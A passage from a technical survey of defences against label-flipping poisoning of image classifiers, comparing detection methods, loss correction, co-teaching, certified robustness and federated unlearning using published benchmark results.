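Recall, the identified fraction α, is the share of flipped samples that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are flipped. Suppose an attacker flips 10,000 of 50,000 labels, and a detector has 80% recall and 90% precision. It flags about 8,889 samples, of which 8,000 are flipped and 889 are not. Deleting all of them leaves 41,111 samples, of which 2,000, or 4.9%, are flipped.

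With paired flips, the defender could swap the flagged labels instead of deleting the images. That corrects 8,000 labels but makes 889 correct ones wrong, leaving 2,889 of the 50,000 labels (5.8%) wrong. That rate is slightly higher than after deletion, but the defender keeps every image. Checking the flagged images by eye could reduce the rate to 4%.

The same detector is much less precise when flips are rare. In the example, it wrongly flags 2.2% of the correct labels. If the attacker had flipped only 500 labels, the detector would find 400 of them and wrongly flag about 1,100 correct ones, so its precision would be 27%.

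### Nearest-neighbour relabelling

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a defence that needs no trained model. For each training sample, it finds the k most similar samples and their most common label. If the fraction of these neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, it gives the sample that label. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

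The method depends on most of the neighbours having correct labels. If all of an image's 11 neighbours belong to its own class, the correct label is the most common one among them 99% of the time at a paired flip rate of 20%, but only 75% of the time at 40%. With 101 neighbours, the figure at 40% rises to 98%, but a larger neighbourhood is more likely to include images of the other class. Paudice and colleagues saw this trade-off in their tests, where using more neighbours worked better against heavy poisoning and using fewer worked slightly better when there was little or none.

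The defence was tested on three two-class problems: diagnosing tumours, detecting spam and telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and repeatedly chose the label flip that did the most harm to a linear classifier. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 on the tumour data, 4.5 on the spam data and 6.0 on the digits. After the defence relabelled samples, the error was close to its original level on all three problems. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

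These results are encouraging but limited. The most harmful flips tend to be far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label is easy to notice because it differs from the labels around it. An attacker who also wanted to avoid detection would flip different samples. The defender also chose k using 100 trusted labels, as many as there were training samples, and could have trained a classifier on those instead and ignored the poisoned data.

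### Small-loss ranking

A defender who has already trained a model can rank the samples by their loss and flag those with the highest loss as possibly flipped. Suppose a network has learned the label proportions exactly but has not memorised individual labels. At a paired flip rate of 40%, it gives every clear picture of a cat a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog". The loss is then 0.51 for a cat labelled "cat" and 0.92 for a cat labelled "dog". At a flip rate of 50%, both losses are 0.69, so the ranking can't separate flipped samples from clean ones.

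*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that, for an ideal network, correctly labeled samples have smaller losses than mislabeled samples with the same given label if the table of flip probabilities is diagonally dominant. With two classes, this requires a flip rate below one half.

Real networks eventually memorise the wrong labels, and the difference in loss between flipped and clean samples shrinks. One remedy is to average each sample's loss over all epochs, so that the early ones count too. Another is to replace the loss with a margin, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the given label.

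The margin helps when flips go to a similar class. Suppose a network gives a blurry image of a cat, correctly labelled "cat", a 40% probability of "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. For a clear image of a cat mislabelled "dog", it gives 45% to "dog" and 50% to "cat". The loss is higher for the blurry image (0.92 against 0.80), so ranking by loss puts the correctly labelled image first. The margin is negative for the blurry image and positive for the mislabelled one, so ranking by margin puts the mislabelled image first.

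### Confident learning

Loss and margin rankings do not show how many samples to remove. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method that estimates this number as well:

1. Split the training set into four parts. Train on three and predict the fourth, in turn, so that every sample gets its probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, calculate a confidence threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the samples that carry its label.
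3. For each sample, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of them as the likely true class. Leave out samples for which no class qualifies.
4. Count the samples for each combination of given label and likely true class. Entries where the two differ are suspected flips.
5. Remove the suspects directly, or rescale the counts to estimate the number of errors of each kind and remove that many of the most suspicious samples.

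In a dataset of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs with 20% paired flips, 4,000 of the images labelled "cat" show cats and 1,000 show dogs. A model that has again learned the proportions exactly gives the cats an 80% probability of "cat" and the dogs 20%. The threshold for "cat" is the average of these probabilities, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the threshold for "dog" is the same. A dog labelled "cat" has an 80% probability of "dog", which is above the threshold, so the method counts it as a flip.

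| Given label | Likely a cat | Likely a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| "Dog" | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The per-class thresholds matter most when the model is more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones, even with somewhat inaccurate probabilities, if the true label is the most common one in every class. In the example, the probability of the true class exceeds the threshold by 0.12. The difference falls to 0.08 at a flip rate of 40%, 0.045 at 45% and zero at 50%, so a higher flip rate requires a more accurate model while also making it harder to train. The proof also assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the class, which is false if an attacker picks particular images.

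On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped at random but unevenly across classes, the count matrix identified 86% to 88% of the flips with a precision of 67% to 70%. With 40% flipped, recall was 84% to 91% and precision was 77% or 78%. At this higher rate, retraining without the suspected samples gave a test accuracy of about 87%, compared with about 60% for training on all the labels. In the most concentrated pattern tested, 60% of the possible class-to-class flips never occurred. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes were split into five pairs and labels were flipped only within each pair, that share would be 89%.

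A large pair of entries in the matrix does not prove an attack, because unpoisoned data can show the same pattern as a paired flip. In the ordinary ImageNet training set, the method found 437 images labelled "green lizard" that looked like chameleons and 435 labelled "chameleon" that looked like green lizards.

### Detectors compared on the same flips

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and had each detector flag exactly 20% of the samples. For every flip a detector misses, it therefore wrongly flags one correct label, so a detector that misses 13% of the flips has 87% recall and 87% precision. Their pair flips probably follow the one-way pattern of Han and colleagues, in which some of the labels in each class are changed to the next class.

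| Share of flips missed | CIFAR-10, pair flips | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-100, pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last epoch | 13.3% | 9.0% | 49.3% |
| Loss averaged over epochs | 15.6% | 7.5% | 47.1% |
| Margin averaged over epochs | 8.3% | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 6.1% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Confident learning, count matrix | 23.1% | 23.8% | 44.6% |

Small-loss ranking missed about half of the pair flips in CIFAR-100 but only 12.6% of the symmetric flips. Margins cut the misses on pair flips by more than half. The last margin method in the table, which Pickler and colleagues introduced, averages the predicted probabilities over the epochs, then compares the given label's average with the highest average among the other labels.

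The fixed quota is somewhat unfair to confident learning, which sets its own cut-off. Even at that cut-off, confident learning missed 15.6% of the CIFAR-10 pair flips, while the new margin method missed 3.3% when it flagged the same number of samples. Confident learning uses cross-validation to avoid memorised labels, but cross-validation does not help every detector. With the fixed quota, it reduced the share of these flips that the count matrix missed from 25.9% to 23.1%, but raised the share that the averaged margin missed from 8.3% to 18.7%.

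A detector's results on artificial flips may overstate how well it finds human errors. On Clothing1M, even the best method missed 28% of the errors.

In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% of the labels in several sets of medical images, in both directions between two classes, and fine-tuned pretrained networks on the result. Their detector, ALED, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features using a method that resists outliers. It flags a sample if the other class explains the sample's features more than twice as well as its labeled class does.

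On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, ALED found 85% of the flips with 84% precision, while confident learning found 42% with 94% precision. These figures are averages of only three runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. In a separate test with 10% of the labels flipped, retraining after ALED's deletions reduced test errors by 34%, compared with 6% for confident learning. Missing flips therefore seems to have done more harm than deleting a few good images. Neither detector worked on a set of 546 breast ultrasound images, where ALED found at most 7% of the flips and confident learning found none. ALED's advantage also shrank when the networks had no pretraining.

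### Features learned without the labels

A neighbour check depends on how it measures similarity, and a network trained on flipped labels learns to treat the flipped images as similar to their new class. In October 2026, Dey and Islam measured how much this affects the check. They used the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues, which flips 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels (3%), chosen so that the network learns to respond to a faint wave pattern. In the dog-to-cat version, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs and 1,499 received the label "cat".

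The check scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped sample scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. With features from the poisoned network, the AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing. With features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, it was 0.967. The same network trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the network's design did not cause the poisoned network's low AUROC.

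Ranking images by the poisoned network's loss also worked poorly. To catch 90% of the dog-to-cat flips this way, the defender would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images. Another check compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every label, after leaving out the fifth of each class that is furthest from its average. It would delete only 2,082. For truck-to-deer flips, loss ranking would delete 14,382 and the DINOv2 check 69.

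Loss ranking did much better in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, perhaps because their flips were random and most of the samples in each class contradicted them. Flips are easier for the network to learn when an attacker selects ones that reinforce one another.

Even with DINOv2's features, deletion removed only part of the dog-to-cat attack. After samples were deleted using class averages and the model was retrained, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.3% to 91.9%, close to the 92.6% reached with correct labels, but the trigger still worked on 24% of dog images, down from 95%. The truck-to-deer attack disappeared almost completely. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam had counted the images that an attacker could relabel while the labels of at least half of their neighbours still matched the new one. They found 265 among the 5,000 dogs and none among the trucks.

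A higher AUROC did not always mean a safer model. On the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check (0.959 against 0.951), but when each method deleted the same number of images, confident learning left 67% of the attack working and the class-average check left 26%. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the few percent of images ranked most suspicious.

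Dey and Islam also let the attacker see the defender's scores. When the attacker chose flips to evade the class-average check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. The neighbour check is harder to evade because the attacker has to find images whose neighbours already carry the wrong label.

The study covers one dataset and one network design. DINOv2 already separates the CIFAR-10 classes well, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 96.3%, and Dey and Islam did not test it on less familiar material such as medical scans. Computing the features took only 8% as long as training the network once.

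### Tracing a wrong prediction back to its causes

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a mistake by the finished model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one such mistake and search for the training samples behind it. An influence function can estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction, but on its own it flags too many innocent samples. Δ-Influence therefore looks at how the estimate changes when the defender alters the test image:

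1. Calculate every training sample's influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, give it a random label and calculate the influences again.
3. Repeat this with other alterations and labels.
4. Flag the training samples whose influence falls sharply in nearly every repetition.
5. Retrain or unlearn without the flagged samples.

Δ-Influence assumes that poisoned samples support one particular combination of image and label, so their influence drops sharply when that combination changes. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger on 500 training images, it found 99% of the poisoned images with 18% precision, flagging about 2,800 images in total. Ordinary influence scores found 67% with 3% precision. Changing only the label kept recall at 98% but reduced precision to 4%, so altering the image mainly keeps correct samples from being flagged.

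With so many false alarms, the choice of repair method matters. Li and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data worked well, while SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the attack but made the model much less accurate.

They tested two attacks with triggers and one that subtly alters images without changing their labels, but no attack that only flips labels. A cat–dog flip would probably be harder to trace, because thousands of mislabelled images may each contribute a little to one wrong prediction, and they share no trigger. Some mistakes would also be unrelated to the attack, since the network of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook a fifth of the dogs for cats without any poisoning. A defender would at least need to trace many mistakes and look for training samples that recur across them.

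### The limit at one half

When an attacker flips half the labels in each class of a pair at random, no detector can find the flips from the images and labels alone. Let q be the probability that an image from the pair shows a cat, and let ρ be the flip rate. The probability that its label is "cat" is

(1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)q

At ρ = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 for every q. A clear cat and a clear dog are then equally likely to be labelled "cat", so the label carries no information about the animal.

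If half the labels in each class are flipped at random, a better algorithm will not help find the flipped ones. Suppose the images fall into two groups, A and B, and either A contains the cats and B the dogs, or the other way round. Both cases produce the same datasets with the same probabilities, but every label that is correct in one case is wrong in the other. A detector that classifies 90% of the labels correctly as flipped or unflipped in the first case will therefore classify only 10% correctly in the second, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing at random.

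When more than half of the labels are flipped, the majority label is wrong. A dataset with 60% of its cat and dog labels flipped looks exactly like one with 40% flipped and the two class names swapped. A detector that relies on the majority label would flag the 40% of labels that are correct and keep the 60% that are flipped.

Clustering can still separate the two groups of images because it does not use the labels, but it does not show which group is the cats. The same is true of clustering with DINOv2's features. To identify the groups, the defender needs information from outside the poisoned dataset, though perhaps very little. If clustering puts 90% of the animals in the right group, the defender can identify the groups correctly 90% of the time from one image with a trusted label, and 99% of the time from a majority vote of five such images. The defender can then flag every image whose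 label differs from its group's class. A pretrained model that matches images to class names, such as CLIP, could replace the trusted labels.

A record of who labelled each image can also help. Suppose two annotators each labelled half of the images, one correctly and the other with every cat and dog label swapped. The overall flip rate is 50%, but each annotator's labels are consistent, and the two sets contradict each other on similar images. Checking one clear image from either annotator shows whose labels to reverse. If both annotators had flipped half of their labels at random, the record would not help.

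## Other defences against flipped labels

A defender can also leave the flipped labels in the training set and limit the harm they do. Some methods change the loss, or choose during training which samples to learn from. Certified defences prove that a prediction would stay the same no matter which labels an attacker flips, up to a certain number. In federated learning, the server cannot see the labels, but it can remove a suspect participant's influence.

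### Loss correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, correct the loss with a matrix T of flip probabilities, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. For cats and dogs with a paired flip rate of ρ, and with rows separated by a semicolon,

T = [1 − ρ, ρ; ρ, 1 − ρ]

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. For an image labelled "cat", this gives

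corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) × loss for "cat" − ρ × loss for "dog"] ÷ (1 − 2ρ)

Suppose the flip rate is 40% and the network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat". The ordinary loss is 0.105 for the label "cat" and 2.303 for "dog", and the corrected losses are −4.29 and 6.70. Cats carry the first label 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average corrected loss is 0.105, exactly the loss on the true label. The individual losses vary far more than before, though, and the problem grows as the flip rate approaches one half:

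| Flip rate | Weight on the loss for the attached label | Weight on the loss for the other label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 |
| 50% | undefined | undefined |
| 60% | −2 | 3 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the two rows of T are identical and 1 − 2ρ is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Above 50%, the inverse exists again, and the correction in effect swaps the labels back, provided the defender knows that most of them are wrong.

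Forward correction applies T to the network's predictions instead of inverting it. If the network gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat and the flip rate is 40%, the probability that the attached label is "cat" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. Training compares this probability with the actual label. If that label is wrongly "dog", memorising it can reduce the loss only from 0.89 to 0.51, whereas without the correction it could reduce the loss from 3.00 to zero. At a flip rate of 50%, the predicted label probability is 50% whatever the network's output, so the gradient is zero and the network cannot learn to tell cats from dogs.

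Patrini and colleagues prove that, if T is invertible, both corrections lead to the same best predictor as training on correct labels. The proof assumes unlimited data, so a large network could still memorise the wrong labels in a finite dataset.

They tested the corrections on the CIFAR-10 pattern that flips labels between cats and dogs in both directions and flips the labels of three other classes one way. The table gives test accuracy for a 32-layer ResNet, which reached 90.1% with ordinary training on correct labels. Each figure comes from a single run.

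| Training method | 20% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| Backward correction, true matrix | 84.4% | 74.3% |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 90.1% | 77.6% |

With the true matrix of label-flip probabilities, forward correction lost almost no accuracy even when most labels in the affected classes were wrong. The matrix supplied information about the flips that was missing from the training data, much as the list of flipped samples did for PGU.

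A defender who does not know the matrix can estimate it by training an ordinary network on the flipped labels. For each class, the method finds an image that the network gives that label with high probability, assumes the image belongs to the class, and uses the network's probabilities for it as a row of T. But if 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", the images most likely to carry the label "cat" are dogs. The method then swaps the two classes and estimates a 40% flip rate instead of 60%, which may explain much of the ten-point gap between the true and estimated matrices.

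On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from images that had both a seller's label and a correct one. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.94% to 69.84%. Fine-tuning the corrected network on 50,000 correct labels raised it to 80.38%. Training on those 50,000 alone gave 75.19%, so the million unreliable labels were worth using, but only together with reliable ones.

### Training on small-loss samples

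Co-teaching, a method from Han and colleagues, trains two networks together. In every batch, each network picks the samples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The share of samples left out rises over the first epochs to roughly the flip rate, which the defender must know or estimate. A single network that picked its own samples would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

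Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on MNIST with 45% of each digit's labels changed to the next digit. Ordinary training gave 56.52% test accuracy, about what a network would score if it memorised every label. Co-teaching reached 87.63%, and MentorNet, an earlier method of selecting samples, reached 80.88%.

Forward correction with an estimated matrix scored 0.24%. Random guessing would have scored 10%, so the network must have learned to tell the digits apart but given them the wrong labels. The estimated matrix is again the likely cause. At this flip rate, 55% of the images of "4" and 45% of the images of "3" carry the label "4", so a small error in the network's probabilities can make the method use a "3" as its representative example of a "4". If that happens for every digit, the corrected network labels each digit as the next one. Co-teaching doesn't use a matrix, so it avoids this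 error, but it also depends on the true label being the more common one.

DivideMix, a method from 2020, keeps the images that co-teaching would leave out but discards their labels. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for samples whose labels are probably correct and one for the rest. Its two networks then jointly predict new labels for the suspect samples. For cat–dog flips, this can save thousands of usable photographs. Flips to one fixed class make a network confident in wrong labels early in training, so the two curves are harder to separate. For this kind of error, DivideMix therefore penalises confident predictions in the first epochs.

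### Adversarial training

Co-teaching and loss correction were designed for random errors. FLORAL, introduced in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025), is designed for an attacker who picks the most damaging samples. It treats training as a game in which a simulated attacker flips the labels of influential training points and the model adjusts to limit the damage. The model is a support vector machine, whose decision boundary depends on a subset of the training points, so those points are natural targets for the simulated attacker.

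Adversarial training originally protected models against small changes to their inputs, which matter mainly for samples near the boundary between classes. Bal and colleagues point out that a flipped label can shift the boundary even when the sample lies far from it. They tested FLORAL against published label-flip attacks, including the one by Paudice and colleagues. As the attacker's budget grew, FLORAL stayed more accurate than baselines trained on the same poisoned data. These results cover only the attacks they tested, and a new attack might do better.

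### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence gives each prediction a number *r* and guarantees that changing up to *r* training labels would not have altered that prediction. Certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies against at least *r* flips.

The defender can calculate the certificate from labels that already contain flips. If it covers 160 flips and the attacker made 160 or fewer, the certificate also covers the true labels, so the model would have made the same prediction if trained on them. The defender does not learn how many labels are wrong or which ones.

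Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such certificates by adding label noise on purpose. Imagine training a huge number of classifiers, each on a copy of the data in which every label flips independently with probability *q*, and taking a vote. An attacker who changes a few labels barely changes the distribution of these random copies, so a large majority cannot disappear. With two classes and a winning share of *p*, the vote is safe against *r* flips if

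r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) ÷ [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))]

With the noise level *q* at 10%, a winning share of 99% is not enough to certify a single flip, and even 99.9999% certifies only three. With *q* at 40%, a share of 99% certifies 19. More noise therefore increases the number of flips a given majority certifies, but makes a large majority harder to reach. A more exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips as this formula.

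Measuring such shares would require training too many networks, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound the vote mathematically without drawing any random labels. The classifier works on image features learned without the labels.

On CIFAR-10, their classifier had 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set. On a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker needed at most 23 flips to change an undefended model's prediction on more than 99% of test images. The certified classifier kept 81.3% certified accuracy at 23 flips. The attacker in these tests may choose new flips for every test image, so the guarantee is stronger than most real situations require.

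### Voting among models trained on separate labels

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into parts and train one model for each part. Every model can learn from all the images but is given the labels for only its own part. The split depends only on the images, so flipping a label cannot move an image to another part. One flip can therefore change at most one model's vote.

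Suppose 1,000 models classify a picture, and 620 vote "cat", 300 "dog" and 80 something else. Each flip can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead by two, so 160 flips can at most tie the vote at 460 each. Ties go to the class listed first, and CIFAR-10 lists "cat" before "dog", so the prediction is safe against 160 flips. If the counts for the two animals were reversed, the tie would go against "dog" and the certificate would cover 159 flips.

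With this method, half of the CIFAR-10 test images were certified against more than 300 label flips, or 0.6% of the training set. On MNIST the figure was over 600, or 1%, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was over 93%. When the attacker could insert or delete whole images, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to nine. The certificates are much stronger when the images can be trusted, because every model can then learn its features from all of them.

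Splitting the training set among more models raises the maximum possible certificate but leaves each model with fewer labels. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has only 50 labels, and no certificate can exceed 500 flips. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs at least *n* samples to classify an image, a training set of *N* samples can tolerate poisoned samples in proportion to *N/n* and no more. Voting would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible.

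A developer who knows who labelled each image could divide the training set by annotator instead. A malicious annotator would then control only one model's vote, however many labels they flipped, and the certificate would be a bound on the number of malicious annotators rather than flipped labels. But each model would train on only one annotator's labels, which is practical only if every annotator labels enough images of every class.

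### Exact certificates

Smoothing and voting give a safe number of flips, but the true limit may be much higher. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) calculates the worst possible attack. It uses the result that an extremely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine. That machine's similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, can be computed from the network's design. Finding the most harmful flips then becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly.

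The calculation gets much harder with each additional label, so Sabanayagam and colleagues worked with graphs in which few nodes have labels. On a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, they calculated what share of 50 test predictions would survive if the attacker had to choose one set of flips for all of them. For a standard graph network, an average of 86.4% survived one flip, 55.6% survived two and 46.8% survived three.

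Far fewer predictions are safe if the attacker may choose different flips for each one. Against four flips, no prediction was safe in that case, while more than 40% were safe when the attacker had to use the same flips for all of them. Requiring the same flips is more realistic, because a developer usually trains a model once. These percentages count unchanged predictions, including any that were wrong before the attack.

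*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) extended exact certificates to CIFAR-10. With strong enough regularisation, the support vector machine gives every training sample the same importance whatever its label. Its prediction is then a vote among all the training labels, weighted by each training image's similarity to the test image. The best attack flips the most heavily weighted labels first, so the certificate only requires counting the flips needed to change the prediction. Some test images were still certified at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set.

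They also improved the certificates for voting. Levine and Feizi have to assume that one flipped label can change any model's vote. Suppose ten models vote eight to two for "cat" over "dog". An attacker must change four "cat" votes to make "dog" win, so on that assumption the certificate covers three flips. If the defender can calculate that changing each "cat" vote takes 70 flips, the attacker needs 280, and the certificate covers 279.

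In one CIFAR-10 setting, an ensemble of ten models certified a median of 219 flips for correctly classified images, while an ensemble of 1,000 certified 173. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than the ensemble. Dividing the data may thus weaken a model that already averages well over its labels. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they become more accurate for ordinary networks as width increases.

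All these numbers are small compared with the number of labels flipped in the unlearning experiments. Swapping half the labels of cats and dogs takes 5,000 flips, and even the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam studied takes 1,500. Certificates are better suited to defending against an attacker who can corrupt a few hundred labels and wants to change particular predictions.

### When the suspect is a participant

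In federated learning, the server may discover after many rounds of training that some participants were malicious. It can exclude them and start again, but then every honest participant has to repeat the work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce that work by using the updates the server received the first time. The server restarts training without the malicious participants and estimates what each honest participant would now send:

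estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

H approximates the Hessian of that participant's loss, and the server builds it from changes in the models and updates over recent rounds. Because estimation errors accumulate, the server requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five. This schedule requires real updates in 222 of 2,000 rounds, a reduction of 89%. The server also requests a real update whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

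In a test on MNIST with 40 malicious participants out of 100, FedRecover removed a backdoor as well as full retraining did and saved participants 88% of the work. The server needed up to 200 gigabytes to store old updates in the experiments, and Cao and colleagues estimate 100 terabytes for a million participants. They tested backdoors and an attack that manipulates the updates directly, but not plain label flipping. FedRecover should also work against label flipping, since it discards everything a malicious participant sent, however they produced it.

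Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) tested their method, *FedUP*, against label flips. It needs only the latest round of updates. The server averages the honest participants' models and the malicious ones separately. It finds the large weights that differ most between the two averages and sets these (3% to 11% of the weights) to zero in the honest average. The honest participants then train for a few more rounds.

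Each malicious participant had swapped 10% of its labels between classes that the model often confuses. In one CIFAR-10 test, four of the ten participants were malicious. FedUP reduced accuracy on the malicious data, scored against the wrong labels, from 59% to 3%, compared with 4% for a retrained model. FedUP took one round, and retraining took 27. Across all the label-flip tests, FedUP took one to four rounds and retraining took 19 to 75.

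However, test accuracy in that example was 78% both before and after the repair. If the participants held equal amounts of data, only about 4% of all labels were wrong, too few to lower accuracy much. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that FedUP removes memorised errors, but provide little evidence about whether it can restore lost accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy rose by up to four points in some settings.

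Setting weights to zero resembles Selective Synaptic Dampening, which failed on cat–dog flips. FedUP then trains on honest participants' data, and that step may account for most of the recovery. Both federated methods also discard the malicious participants' correct labels, which made up 90% of their data in the FedUP tests. Wrongly removing an honest participant need not do much harm, since it lowered test accuracy by at most two points in Romandini and colleagues' tests.

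### How the approaches compare

The table includes the main unlearning and detection methods from earlier sections. Flip rates refer to the whole training set unless the entry names particular classes.

| Approach | When it acts | What the defender needs | Flips tested or certified | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence updates | After training | List of flips and their true labels | 5–50%, paired | Seconds | Only for strongly convex losses |
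| PGU | After training | List of flips, stored image statistics, some correct labels | 5–50%, paired | Part of a training run, more for long lists | None |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | After training | List of flips and the remaining training data | 40% in five classes; up to 80% symmetric | About ten epochs | None |
| SAP | After training | Training data, but no list | Up to 25% | One change to the weights | None |
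| CUTS | After training | Similar images and the type of flip, but no list | 40% in affected classes; up to 80% symmetric | Fine-tuning on a small set | None |
| Detection and deletion | Before training or retraining | Training data | 3–40% | Scoring plus a full training run | Only under assumptions about the flips |
| Forward loss correction | During training | Training data and the flip probabilities, known or estimated | 20% and 60% in five classes | One training run, or two if estimating | Same best predictor as with correct labels, given unlimited data |
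| Co-teaching | During training | Training data and the approximate flip rate | 45%, to the next class | Two networks | None |
| FLORAL | During training | Training data | Attacks of several sizes | Simulated attacks throughout training | No certified number of flips |
| Randomised smoothing | During training | Training data and features learned without labels | 175 flips for half of CIFAR-10 test images | Close to ordinary linear training | For each prediction |
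| Voting | During training | Training data with trustworthy images | Over 300 flips for half of CIFAR-10 test images | Up to 1,000 or more small training runs | For each prediction |
| Exact certificates | During training | Training data and a very wide network | Up to 1,000 flips for some CIFAR-10 test images | One calculation per test image | Exact in the limit of infinite width |
| FedRecover | After training | List of malicious participants and all stored updates | No plain label flips | About 12% of retraining for participants | Close to retraining for strongly convex losses |
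| FedUP | After detection | List of malicious participants and the latest updates | About 3–5% | One to four rounds | None for ordinary networks |

The accuracy figures behind this table cannot be used to rank the defences. Three of the studies discussed earlier flipped 40% of the labels in the same five CIFAR-10 classes, or nearly did so, and then trained a network with no defence. Accuracy was 74.5% in *Subtract the Corruption*, 80.11% in the test by Kim and colleagues and 89.36% in *Forget or Fine-tune?*. The 15-point gap comes only from differences in the networks and their training, and it is larger than most of the differences between defences. Patrini and colleagues used the same pattern at 20% and 60%, and Han and colleagues used a different pattern on much easier images.

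Certified results can't be compared directly with results from random label flips. A certificate for 300 flips covers the worst 300 that any attacker could choose, while a test with 40% of labels flipped at random measures only one selection. A method can do well in such a test and still fail when an attacker chooses a few dozen labels to flip.

A fair comparison would give every method the same poisoned dataset and network, and give unlearning a list of poisoned samples from a real detector. Most of the unlearning results above used a perfect list, which loss correction and co-teaching never receive. Patrini and colleagues gave their best-performing version the true flip matrix, which most defenders would also lack.

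The choice often depends on whether a model has already been trained. Forward correction and co-teaching add little extra work if they are used from the start. Using either after a model has been poisoned means training again, which takes the time that unlearning is meant to save.
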